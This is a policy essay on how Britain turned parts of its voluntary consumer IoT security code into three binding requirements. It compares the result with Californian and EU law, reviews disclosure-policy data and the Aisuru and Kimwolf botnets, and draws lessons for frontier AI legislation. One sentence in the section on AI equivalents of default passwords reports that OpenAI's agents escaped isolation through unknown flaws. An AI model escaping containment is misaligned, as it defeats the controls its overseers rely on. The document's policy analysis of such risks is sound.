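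The last test rules out more guidelines than it might seem to. Guideline 10, on monitoring telemetry, does not apply to a device that sends no usage data back. Encryption can strain a small battery-powered sensor with a slow processor. In its response to the 2019 consultation, the UK government accepted that some guidelines would not suit every device. A rule that needs many exceptions is harder to write and easier to evade. A requirement to publish an email address avoids this problem because any manufacturer can meet it.

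New flaws keep turning up in devices after they go on sale. The NCSC argued that a device stays at high risk if nobody can easily report those flaws and owners do not know whether it still receives updates. It said the other ten guidelines would make little difference in that situation.

Bellman and van Oorschot (2020), in *Best Practices for IoT Security*, ranked all thirteen guidelines differently, by how hard each would be to carry out and how much it would improve security. They rated five as easy and highly effective, which made them strong candidates for regulation: unique passwords, secure storage of passwords and keys, secure communication, a small attack surface and the protection of personal data. They rated a vulnerability disclosure policy as easy but not very effective, and software updates as effective but hard. On this ranking, unique passwords were the only one of Britain's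 three choices that belonged in the first law.

Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Bellman and van Oorschot were rating secure, automatic updates, which are far harder to provide than a statement of how long updates will last. They also acknowledged that some of their ratings were subjective. Their doubt about disclosure policies is harder to dismiss. They argued that a contact address achieves little unless the company fixes the problems people report, and the NCSC's reasoning depends on the same assumption.

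From the record, cost seems to have mattered too. In its central estimate, DCMS put the continuing cost to manufacturers at £4.9m a year, including the cost of assessing their own products. That averages about £29,000 for each of the 170 manufacturers it had identified. Most of the £212m total was one-off spending, such as the cost of reading the new rules and disposing of stock that failed to meet them.

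Manufacturers in the UK Government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* survey generally found the requirements straightforward to implement, except for stating how long security updates would last. Printing a date costs almost nothing, but the company then has to pay engineers until that date and may depend on suppliers that have made no such commitment. Of the 33 manufacturers surveyed, 19 (58%) said they already provided information on reporting security issues for all their products. That is about three times the share that researchers found by checking company websites in 2020, so the surveyed companies were probably better than average or judged themselves generously.

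### Turning outcomes into actions

It must also be possible to tell whether a company has followed a practice, and much of the code did not meet that condition. Bellman and van Oorschot distinguish an outcome, which is a goal, from an action, which is a means of reaching it. "Store user passwords securely" is an outcome, and scrambling the passwords with a named, officially approved method is an action that achieves it. They found that only the first two of the thirteen guidelines, those on default passwords and disclosure policies, implied a particular action.

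Most other security advice also told manufacturers what to achieve and left them to work out how. DCMS had published a collection of advice from 69 documents to help companies follow the code. Bellman and van Oorschot classed 91% of its 1,014 items as outcomes. The same research group later applied a more detailed method to almost the same collection and found that about a third of the items were actionable. The exact share of advice that left out the how depends heavily on the definition, but it was a majority by either method.

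Leaving a requirement like "communicate securely" undefined is tolerable in a voluntary code, and sometimes useful, because companies can choose the method that suits their product. But a regulator cannot fairly fine a company for failing to meet that requirement until somebody has decided what counts as secure. Without a definition, a manufacturer using outdated encryption could argue that it had complied, and a careful manufacturer could not tell whether it had done enough.

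Bellman (2022), in *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets*, tested the code more closely. In this method, a reader asks a series of questions about each piece of advice: whether it is clear and focused on one topic, whether it names a technique or a specific rule, and whether it implies steps that a company could take with reasonable resources. Only one of the thirteen guidelines, the one on passwords, passed as a whole. Nine failed the first question because they packed several topics into one paragraph. When Bellman split the guidelines into 28 parts, seven passed. The ETSI standard, which had already split the guidelines into 67 short provisions, did better, with 29 passes (43%).

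These results closely match the eventual law. The top three guidelines contain eight parts, and Bellman classed three as actionable: unique passwords, a public contact for reporting flaws, and a published minimum period for updates. The British rules cover exactly these three. The five parts left out were acting on reports in good time, making software securely updatable, issuing updates in good time, making sure that updates do not disrupt the device, and being able to isolate and replace devices that cannot receive them. One person did most of the coding, and officials had chosen their three requirements in 2019, so the match does not prove that they chose them for being actionable. It does suggest that clear wording strongly influenced which parts became law.

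Britain left four other parts of the code voluntary even though they were also worded clearly enough to act on. One forbids passwords written permanently into the software, and a tester would usually have to extract and search the software to find them. Another is that a device should raise an alert if somebody alters its software, which a tester can check only by tampering with it. The other two concern personal data, which data protection law already covered. By contrast, an inspector can check most of the compulsory parts by setting up the device and reading the company's website.

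### What the Regulations require

The final wording is in the UK Government's 2023 Regulations, *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)*, which set out the detail of the PSTI regime.

**Passwords.** Each password must be unique to the individual product or set by the user. If it is unique to the product, it must not be:

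- based on a counter, as with "password1" and "password2"
- based on publicly available information
- based on an identifier such as a serial number, unless the manufacturer has used an accepted form of encryption or keyed hashing, which mixes the number with a secret so that outsiders cannot work out the result
- guessable in some other way that good industry practice would not accept.

The last item covers weak passwords that the other items don't. The Regulations define good practice as what one would reasonably expect of a skilled and experienced cryptographer, which gives a court a more definite standard than the word "secure".

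The rule does not require a device to have a password, and it sets no standard for passwords that users choose, so an owner may still pick "admin". It also does not apply to a device in its factory default state (as it left the factory or after a full reset). A manufacturer can therefore ship every camera with the same set-up password, as long as the owner has to replace it before normal use. The code was stricter on this point and said that no device should be resettable to a universal password.

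The manufacturer must publish at least one point of contact for reporting security issues. It must also say when a person who reports an issue will receive an acknowledgement, and when they will receive status updates until the issue is resolved. It must make this information available to everyone in English, free of charge, without requiring them to request it or give personal details.

The manufacturer must publish the minimum period, with an end date, for which it will provide security updates, in language that readers without technical knowledge can understand. If it sells the product on its own website, the period must be as prominent as the main description of the product. The manufacturer may extend the period but may not shorten it. This requirement applies only to hardware and software that can receive security updates. The smart lock that F-Secure's consultants picked in 2019 could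 not receive them, so on a plain reading its maker would have had no update period to publish for the lock itself.

### A camera judged clause by clause

Suppose a company sells a home camera in Britain. The password is the serial number printed on the base, and it keeps working after setup. The company's website gives an email address for security reports but no response times. The product page promises "two years of security updates".

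| Clause | What the company has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password unique to the product or set by the user | Each camera has a different serial number | Pass |
| Password not based on a serial number without accepted encryption or keyed hashing | Used the serial number itself | Fail |
| Published contact for security reports | Published an email address | Pass |
| Published time for an acknowledgement | Published nothing | Fail |
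| Published times for status updates | Published nothing | Fail |
| Minimum update period published prominently | Stated two years on the product page | Pass |
| Update period has an end date | Gave no date | Fail |

The camera fails all three requirements, although a buyer who read only the code's headings might think it met them. Manufacturers often issue serial numbers in sequence, so an attacker who buys one camera could guess the passwords of thousands of others. The phrase "two years" is ambiguous because the period could start at purchase or at the product's launch. If it ran from a launch in January 2025, somebody who bought the camera in December 2026 would get about a month of updates.

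Fixing this would be cheap. The only change to the camera itself would be making owners choose a password during set-up. The company could also add two sentences about response times to its website and replace "two years" with a date.

The repaired camera would be legal but might not be very secure. The company could promise to acknowledge reports within six months, because the Regulations set no maximum. It could send regular status updates saying that it had not yet fixed the flaw. The published period could be two years or two months, because the Regulations set no minimum.

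### What the law left out

The code said that companies should act on reported flaws "in a timely manner" and provide timely updates. The law instead requires them to publish when they will reply to reports and until when they will provide updates. The UK government also dropped the code's requirements to give reasons for the length of the support period and to make updates easy to install. It had announced some of this in 2020, when it said that it would require only a statement of the minimum support period, not a full end-of-life policy.

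There were good reasons to be cautious about requiring "timely" repairs by law. A weak password and a flaw in a supplier's chip take very different amounts of time to fix, and a fixed deadline might encourage a company to release a hasty update that breaks the device. But a law could let each company choose its own target for repairing serious flaws, require it to publish the target, and penalise it for repeatedly missing the target without a good explanation. That would preserve most of the flexibility and bring the rule closer to the code's aim.

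Publishing information has some value. A researcher who has been promised a reply within five days can complain publicly when none comes, and a shopper can compare the dates when security support ends for two devices. But legislators who select only what is easy to write down and check will tend to end up with duties to publish things. Before passing the law, they should compare the draft with the original code line by line and record what was left out and why.

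### Three ways to write the rule

When a rule requires an outcome, someone has to specify the actions that satisfy it before a company can know whether it has complied. Britain specified most of those actions in the Regulations. California left much of this to the courts, and the EU is leaving much of it to standards bodies.

California's SB 327 contains a general duty and a safe harbour, which is a specific practice that the law accepts as good enough. Under the general duty, a manufacturer must fit a device with reasonable security features that suit its function and the information it handles. For devices that people can log in to from outside their local network, the safe harbour accepts as reasonable either a factory password unique to each device or a feature that makes users create a new password or other means of logging in before they first gain access.

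The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It lists thirteen properties, such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a limited attack surface. A product must have those that the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows are relevant. The Act adds eight duties on handling vulnerabilities, including fixing them without delay. Manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time.

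| Law | Certainty | Coverage | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 327 | High for passwords, low for everything else | Potentially any serious weakness, depending on the courts | The meaning of "reasonable" can change without a new law, but only as cases arise |
| Britain's PSTI regime | High for most requirements | Three subjects | Ministers can add requirements with Parliament's approval |
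| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Low until standards supply the detail | Most aspects of security, from design to the end of support | Standards bodies can update the detail while the Act stays the same |

Whether the camera complies depends on which parts of the code a law makes binding. In California, its password would probably qualify for the safe harbour, because every serial number is different and the law, unlike Britain's, doesn't ban guessable passwords. The missing response times and end date would matter only if a court found them relevant to the general duty, which seems unlikely. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, the camera would almost certainly fail on the password, and two years of support would be too short for a product that most people keep for longer. The company would also have to fix reported flaws, which the British rules don't require.

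California's general duty gives manufacturers little guidance, though it looks like the most flexible of the three. Only the state's attorney general and certain local government lawyers can enforce the law, so private lawsuits will not produce regular rulings on what is reasonable. A company that wants certainty will follow the safe harbour and may do nothing more, so in practice the law could work mainly as a password rule.

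Certainty matters most to small companies. DCMS estimated that 72% of the manufacturers affected were small, and Bellman expected few small or medium-sized ones to have much in-house security expertise. These companies can follow a short list of requirements without hiring a consultant. The EU's duties require them to assess the risks of each product and justify their decisions, although detailed standards should make this easier.

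For a first law, Britain's approach is the safest of the three, provided that ministers can add to the list. Companies know what to do, the regulator can identify a breach, and a mistake affects only a few practices. The EU's approach gives the public much more protection, but it depends on standards that take years to write, which a legislature acting early may not have. The two can be combined, as Britain's password rule does on a small scale. It bans specific weak passwords and has a general clause covering any others that a competent expert would reject.

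The power to add requirements matters little if nobody uses it. British ministers have amended the Regulations since 2023 to accept certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels as evidence of compliance, so changing them is feasible. But that change made the existing requirements easier to meet and added no new ones.

### The objection that three requirements were too few

The 2019 consultation drew 60 formal written responses, 49 of which addressed whether the top three guidelines were the right baseline. Many respondents agreed that they were, and the ban on default passwords was particularly popular. Several wanted the law to include more of the guidelines, or all thirteen. The government had offered an option under which shops could sell only products whose label showed compliance with the entire code.

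One respondent warned of "a race to the bottom" in which companies would meet the three requirements and neglect the rest. To prevent this, they wanted the government to recognise companies that followed all thirteen guidelines. Another respondent argued that the requirements for each device should depend on the risks it posed to consumers. The EU later took a similar approach, which makes some sense because a flaw in a door lock can do more damage than one in a light bulb.

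The UK government replied that the three requirements were the right ones "in the first instance". It planned to add others in stages and promised to review the code every two years. Meanwhile, it encouraged manufacturers to follow all thirteen guidelines and said it would examine whether they could tell retailers which of the other ten their products met. The promise of further requirements made a short list easier to defend, but it did not bind later ministers, and the amended Regulations still contain only the original three.

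The fear that a weak law would start a race to the bottom was probably exaggerated for devices. Few manufacturers were following the code, so there was little good practice for the law to undermine. A company that already encrypted its customers' data had no obvious reason to stop just because the law did not mention it.

The objection is stronger in an industry whose leading companies already do more than a short law would require. Frontier AI is such an industry, and several of its developers have already weakened their promises. If a statute covered only a few practices, a company could point to its compliance while quietly abandoning others. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring companies to announce publicly when they drop a voluntary practice, which would take little effort and leave them free to change their minds. The statute could also set a date by which ministers must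 either add to the list of required practices or explain to the legislature why they have not.

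## What the device rules changed and what they missed

Britain's three requirements took effect in April 2024. Since then more manufacturers have followed them, although many still do not. But the largest botnets on record appeared after that date, and the requirements barely address most of the methods their operators used.

### Disclosure policies from 2018 to 2025

The longest record of manufacturers' behaviour is the yearly survey of vulnerability disclosure policies that DCMS used to argue for the law. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) extend it to 2025 in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*. They identify the best-selling connected products at large retailers around the world, then search each manufacturer's website for a way to report a security flaw. The share of manufacturers with a reporting channel has more than quadrupled since 2018.

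| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | – |
| 2019 | 13.30% | +3.60 |
| 2020 | 18.90% | +5.60 |
| 2021 | 21.60% | +2.70 |
| 2022 | 27.11% | +5.51 |
| 2023 | 23.99% | −3.12 |
| 2024 | 35.59% | +11.60 |
| 2025 | 40.53% | +4.94 |

The British Regulations date from September 2023, so 2023 is a natural dividing line. On that comparison the law looks very effective:

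2018 to 2023: (23.99 − 9.70) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.9 percentage points a year

2023 to 2025: (40.53 − 23.99) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.3 percentage points a year

The dip in 2023 exaggerates the contrast between the two periods. The researchers greatly enlarged their sample that year, and the companies they added were apparently less likely to have a policy, which lowered the figures for the end of the first period and the start of the second. If the dividing line moves back to 2022, the contrast almost disappears, with growth of 4.4 points a year before and 4.5 after. Panesar and colleagues conclude that adoption is not accelerating. At the present rate, they don't expect every manufacturer to have a policy until about 2040.

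That conclusion may be too gloomy. A comparison that starts in 2022 understates growth, because it sets the smaller sample against the larger and weaker one. Measuring growth separately before and after the enlargement is fairer, and gives 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 8.3 from 2023 to 2025. Most of the later growth was an 11.6-point rise between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, as the British rules took effect. The next rise was 4.9 points, close to the earlier rate. A law that pushed one group of manufacturers to meet a deadline and then had little further effect would produce this pattern, but so could other things, and two annual changes are limited evidence.

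The market also keeps changing. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, 35 manufacturers dropped out because they had stopped selling connected devices or their websites had disappeared, and 68 joined. Only 16 of the newcomers (24%) had a disclosure policy. Without the newcomers, the share with a policy in 2025 would have been 43%. Among the manufacturers already in the survey, 24 gained a policy and five lost one. A regulator that persuades every current manufacturer to comply will therefore face new ones the following year, many of which may never have heard of the rule.

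### Signs of the British law at work

Panesar and colleagues also check whether each policy gives some indication of timing, because the Regulations require manufacturers to publish response times. This stricter test gives better evidence that the law itself made a difference. The share of manufacturers with a policy that met it more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to 21.2%, and rose to 27.7% (136 of 491) in 2025.

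Among companies that had policies, the share that gave response times also rose, from 60% in 2024 to 68% in 2025. A general improvement in security habits would not necessarily have led companies to add this detail. Some of the new policies mention the PSTI Act by name. Others are in the legal section of a company's website, where someone who has found a flaw may not look.

The 27.7% is not Britain's compliance rate, because the survey covers manufacturers worldwide and some do not sell in Britain. For a closer look at what shoppers can buy, the researchers checked the manufacturers of popular connected products at 14 retailers. Adding up the results for each shop gives these totals:

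| Shops in | Manufacturers with a policy, 2024 | Manufacturers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Continental Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

A change in sampling explains at least part of why American shops appear to have improved far more than British ones. The United States has no equivalent national law, so a real gap of that size would make it hard to credit the British rules with much. The researchers checked at most 15 manufacturers per shop in 2025, compared with as many as 29 the year before. At Best Buy, they found 13 manufacturers with a policy in both years, but the shop's score rose from 57% to 87% because the sample shrank from 23 manufacturers to 15. Target, the only American shop whose sample did not shrink, went from 67% to 73%.

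Four of the British shops each had 15 manufacturers in both years, so their figures are easier to compare. Their combined score rose from 73% to 90%. Currys, John Lewis and Argos all reached 100%, and Currys had scored 67% a year earlier. Amazon UK rose from 47% to 60%, but the researchers had changed how they chose products on Amazon, so the rise is less reliable than its position at the bottom of the list.

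Even with identical samples, American shops would be a poor control group. A manufacturer usually publishes one disclosure policy, so a policy written for British customers also counts in the United States. Some companies may also have been preparing for EU or Australian rules. The law probably helped, since response times became more common and the big British chains improved quickly, but nobody can say how many of the new policies it caused.

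The shop figures count manufacturers rather than sales, and they count a brand once for each shop that stocks it. Still, they suggest that a British shopper who buys a popular product from a large chain now usually gets one whose maker has a policy for receiving reports of security flaws. Makers of some sensitive products are less likely to have such a policy. Worldwide, 88% of television makers had one in 2025, compared with 33% of companies that mainly make security products and 20% of those in health and fitness.

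### Passwords and update periods as the rules began

Disclosure policies are only one of Britain's three requirements. For the other two, the main evidence comes from the months around April 2024.

The UK Government survey of manufacturers ran from November 2023 to April 2024, and only 33 of the 394 companies the researchers had identified took part. Of those 33, 58% already met the requirement on reporting security issues for all their products, 52% met the password requirement for all of them, and 27% published update periods for all of them. For each requirement, at least 85% thought they were very or quite likely to comply by the deadline.

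Some companies refused to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, which may help explain why the 33 participants did better than average. The researchers also checked public information about 70 companies. Only 24 (34%) visibly met the requirement on reporting security issues, and for 34 the researchers could not tell whether the company published an update period.

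SafeShark, a company that tests connected products, checked 124 of them just after the rules took effect and found that 92 (74%) failed, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). SafeShark has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, because manufacturers worried about the law are its potential customers, and it did not explain how it chose the products. Still, it did not exaggerate how few manufacturers publish information on reporting flaws. It found this information on 41% of manufacturers' websites, close to the government's 34% and the 36% that the yearly survey found in 2024.

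Only about a quarter of the product websites gave an end date for security support, almost the same share as the 26% of products that passed overall. Missing dates therefore probably explain most of the failures, as they did in the earlier Which? sample, where at most 1.6% of products could have met all three requirements.

A rise from at most 1.6% to 26% is large even though the figures come from different samples, and SafeShark's commercial interest would tend to make the later figure too low. Under the voluntary code, manufacturers had neglected stating an update period more than any other practice, and this may be the practice the law changed most. But three-quarters of the products in SafeShark's check were apparently still breaking a law Parliament had passed 16 months earlier. Legislators should not assume that companies will be ready when a law takes effect just because they say so.

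### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru is a botnet that appeared in 2024 and reuses code from Mirai. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that it consisted mostly of home routers, security cameras and video recorders. In October 2025, Aisuru's operators used it to start a variant called Kimwolf. According to The Hacker News (2026), Kimwolf spread to more than two million Android devices, most of them off-brand televisions.

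In November 2025 the combined botnet launched an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second and lasted 35 seconds. The 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity had reached 620 gigabits, or 0.62 terabits, per second:

31.4 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 51

An attack's size is a poor guide to the damage it does. Cloudflare, a company that sells protection against such attacks, measured the record attack and blocked it automatically. Smaller attacks by Aisuru did more harm, repeatedly knocking game servers offline and slowing the connections of people who merely shared an internet provider with the infected devices. Robert Coelho, who has defended game servers since the Mirai attacks, told KrebsOnSecurity that withstanding the new ones took at least a million dollars a month in network capacity, which most organisations could not afford.

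On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The four had hijacked more than three million devices worldwide and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some to extort money, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Three million is five times Mirai's peak, though the department did not say whether all the devices were infected at once. Estimates of Aisuru's size alone ranged from 300,000 devices to Cloudflare's one to four million. By any of these estimates, the botnets grew much less than their attacks did, and faster home internet connections probably explain part of the difference.

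The police operation in March did not quickly end large attacks. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter and 805 in the second. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare (2026) said the operation may have caused the drop. The second-quarter surge makes that explanation doubtful, although attackers were also turning to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers and need fewer hijacked devices.

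Seizing a botnet's control servers also leaves the devices as insecure as before. When American authorities dismantled the botnet Rapper Bot in August 2025, the operators of a rival botnet, Aisuru, took over many of its devices. An engineer at the network security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that even a cleaned device is generally reinfected within minutes of going back online. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that new botnets have copied Kimwolf's methods.

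### How the attackers got in

Mirai mostly tried common factory passwords. Newer botnets have used several other methods, and Britain's three requirements would have prevented few of them.

| Method | Would a British requirement have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Using factory-default settings | Yes, if the setting was a shared or guessable password that the Regulations ban |
| Exploiting known flaws in outdated software | No. A manufacturer must say how long it will provide updates, but it need not fix a particular flaw |
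| Exploiting flaws unknown to the manufacturer | Sometimes. A contact point helps if somebody finds and reports the flaw before attackers use it, and the manufacturer then repairs it |
| Sending malicious software from a manufacturer's own update server | No |
| Reaching devices inside a home network through a proxy service | No, unless the attacker also relied on a default password |

The evidence for these methods varies. KrebsOnSecurity treats Aisuru's use of previously unknown flaws as a long-standing rumour. The Chinese security company XLab, citing several sources, reported that the group had broken into an update server belonging to Totolink, which makes cheap routers. In that case, owners who installed updates promptly might have been worse off than those who ignored them.

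Kimwolf's main innovation was to attack through residential proxies, services that send their customers' internet traffic through other people's home connections, often without those people knowing. One such network, IPIDEA, allegedly recruited devices through at least 600 Android apps containing hidden software. Home routers normally block connections from outside, but Kimwolf's operators could enter through a proxy and attack other devices in the home, such as televisions, that the router would otherwise have protected.

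Several of the guidelines that Britain left voluntary address these problems more directly. Under guideline 6, manufacturers should close ports a device does not need, which would give an intruder on the home network fewer ways in. Guideline 7 calls for checks that nobody has altered the software. Neither guarantees safety, especially if an attacker controls the manufacturer's systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover more of these weaknesses once it applies in full.

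### Why harm continued after the law

The remaining harm from insecure devices has at least four causes, and making the existing rules stricter would address only some of them. A botnet of three million devices is therefore not enough to show that the law failed.

Many devices in use are older than the law. Britain's rules apply to devices that businesses supply from 29 April 2024, including unsold stock, and manufacturers complained that they might have to scrap products. The rules do not cover a router that somebody bought in 2019. If owners replaced their devices at a steady rate over eight years, only about a third of the devices in British homes would have come under the rules by December 2026. Requiring better products will not speed up replacement. Internet providers could warn customers whose devices are infected, or governments could pay people to replace the worst ones.

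Frontier AI is different when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because one new safeguard can protect every user on the same day. A model that anyone can download is more like the old router. People can keep running their copies with whatever safeguards they had at release, so a rule made after release is much less useful.

Regulators also cannot practically reach some sellers. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) describes the devices in Kimwolf as uncertified Android TV boxes. Panesar and colleagues found a GPS tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name, and a second product whose supposed manufacturer seemed to sell trousers. Nobody can report a flaw to a company they cannot identify, and a regulator cannot easily fine it. The government's survey found that 88% of the brands it mapped sold through online marketplaces, so a law may have to reach these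 sellers through the marketplaces.

The law also covers only devices sold in Britain. Cameras in any country can attack a website in London, and in the first half of 2026 Cloudflare traced more attack requests to Brazil and the United States than to any other country. Even if every device sold in Britain complied, the country could still suffer most of these attacks. The law makes devices abroad more secure only when manufacturers sell the same improved product there.

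Other flaws fall outside all three requirements. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) lists Linksys and Zyxel among the makers of hijacked equipment, and both had disclosure policies in the 2025 survey. Some of the Zyxel products were business firewalls, which a consumer law would not normally cover. The remedy for flaws outside the requirements is to add new ones, such as secure updates, and to make the list easy to amend when attackers change their methods.

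A manufacturer can publish everything the law requires without repairing any flaws. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, passed both parts of the disclosure test in 2025 but responded to only 11% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the platform that handles them. Weber, a barbecue company that also passed, responded to 33% within those times. Some reports may have concerned flaws that take months to investigate, but a contact address is of little use to customers if the company is slow to deal with reports.

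Qardio, which made heart monitors and similar products, also passed both parts. The researchers learned afterwards that it had apparently stopped shipping products in late 2024, although customers reported that its website kept taking orders until August 2025. Security researchers had found several vulnerabilities in its apps and its blood pressure monitor. The policy was still online, but the company may have had nobody left to act on it.

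Other companies failed to maintain the information they had published. Tefal's product manuals linked to a disclosure policy that no longer loaded. HP, one of the three companies that had pledged to follow the voluntary code, had a security.txt file with broken links to both its policy and its encryption details. An automated monthly check would catch most of these faults at almost no cost. But getting security flaws repaired requires a rule that makes the company responsible for what happens after somebody reports a problem. An AI law would have the same gap if it required developers to publish safety frameworks but not to follow them.

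### The password ban on its own

None of this evidence shows how many attacks the ban on default passwords has prevented, even though Mirai had made the ban the best known of the three requirements. The yearly survey does not cover passwords. Britain introduced all three requirements on the same day, so researchers could not trace a later change in attacks to any one of them. California had already been encouraging unique passwords since 2020, and manufacturers that sell worldwide may have changed their products then.

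There was also limited room for improvement, because about 90% of the products in the Which? sample already passed the check on default passwords before the law. The 52% in the government's survey is the share of companies that said they met a stricter legal definition for every product they sold. Another 18% said the requirement was not relevant to them. Because the 90% and 52% figures measure different things, the difference between them does not show the effect of the ban.

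Attack statistics don't reliably measure the rules' effect either. Cloudflare still attributed 57 petabytes (57 million gigabytes) of the traffic it blocked in August 2026 to Mirai, but that label covers a family of software whose members infect devices in different ways. Aisuru, for example, descends from Mirai and can get in without default passwords, so Mirai traffic could keep growing even if every default password disappeared. Attackers may have changed their methods because default passwords became rarer, or because they found something that worked better. The size of a botnet also doesn't show how many devices attackers tried and failed to hijack.

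*Superspreaders* identified the manufacturers of infected devices. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by also identifying the models and recording when each first went on sale. They could then buy the same models and check them for default passwords. If default passwords were common among infected models from before April 2024 and rare among later ones, that would be good evidence that the ban worked. It would not be conclusive, because newer models have had less time to become infected and may be more secure in other ways.

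The ban is still worth having because it costs little and closes a route that attackers have used at enormous scale. But a legislator who wants to learn from a law should arrange the measurements before it takes effect. For AI developers, that could mean recording each company's practices for a year beforehand and using the same companies in every later comparison. Where a delay would do little harm, requirements could also start at different times, perhaps six months apart, so that researchers have some chance of separating their effects.

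## What a first binding baseline for frontier AI developers would contain

Three American states and the EU have already turned parts of the voluntary AI codes into law, so a legislator drafting a baseline can start from those laws. New York's reason for acting resembles Britain's reason for regulating devices. In the opening findings of the amended RAISE Act (S. 8828; New York State Senate, 2026), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. They made disclosure mandatory because not all developers gave the public consistent and sufficient information.

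### Duties that already bind developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. It uses the same template as the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus that regulation should centre on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

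The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The table's EU column also covers promises that companies make by signing the code of practice. The Illinois column follows the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
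|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the Act. Signatories of the code write one and give it to the Commission |
| Follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Signatories commit to this |
| Test models before release | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides | Yes, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave |
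| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", which the code puts at 2 to 15 days |
| Secure model weights | Describe the company's practices | Describe the company's practices | Describe the company's practices | Provide "adequate" cybersecurity |
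| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through the EU's general whistleblower law |

The second row contains the biggest change from the voluntary codes. *California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that ignores its framework now risks a penalty as well as the criticism it risked under the Seoul commitments.

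The states leave the content of the framework largely to the company. New York's law lists ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. None of the three laws requires every developer to run a particular test. A company is legally required to test whether its model can help with biological weapons only if it has committed to that test in its framework.

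The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. But the Act uses vague words like "adequate", so most of the detail about what a company has to do comes from the voluntary code.

Whistleblowers matter more under these laws than under the device rules because so much happens on company premises. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a ban on retaliation and a requirement to provide anonymous reporting channels. Illinois also requires companies to give an employee who raises a concern monthly updates on the investigation. New York dropped its whistleblower protections during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

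### Looking for AI's default password

The ban on default passwords was an ideal first rule because it targeted a plainly bad practice, cost little, suited every device with a password and was easy to check. Several practices in AI are close equivalents.

Releasing a powerful model without a safety report is hard to defend, and easy to prevent and detect. But a missing report is more like a device maker's failure to say how long it will provide security updates than like a bad password, because it does not itself let an attacker in.

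Letting any employee copy a model's weights is a security hole that outsiders cannot see. Closing it is harder than changing a password because many researchers work with the weights every day.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, few people would defend testing a model's hacking skills where it can reach the internet. But a developer cannot be sure of containing its models, whereas a manufacturer can be sure of eliminating default passwords. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, and they escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

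The closest match may be threatening legal action against people who report flaws in good faith. Any company can stop at almost no cost, and anyone can check its terms of service for a promise to stop. But the benefit is smaller, because the company still has to fix the flaw.

None of these practices meets all the conditions, so a first AI law has no rule as good as the password ban. Most of its early requirements will look more like Britain's other two, which require manufacturers to publish a contact point and an update period.

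### Scoring the candidates

The table scores each candidate AI requirement from 0 to 2 on five tests suggested by the British government's reasons for choosing its top three guidelines. The tests are whether the requirement would make a large difference, has a proportionate cost, suits every company covered, is worded clearly enough for a company to know what to do, and can be checked. On the last test, a practice earns 2 points if anyone can check it from outside the company and 1 if an inspector needs access. A ban on default passwords would score the maximum of 10.

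| Requirement | Effect | Cost | Suits all | Clear | Checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Follow the framework | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Publish a safety report by release | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Report incidents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Give outside researchers a channel and legal protection | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Test for named dangerous capabilities | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
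| Let outsiders evaluate models | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Meet a minimum standard of weight security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

These are judgements, and another person would change some of them. The reasons matter more than the totals.

**Publishing and following a framework.** Publishing a framework is cheap and easy to check, but it scores only 1 for effect because a company can publish a weak one. Following the framework scores lower on clarity than publishing it because vague thresholds make a breach hard to prove.

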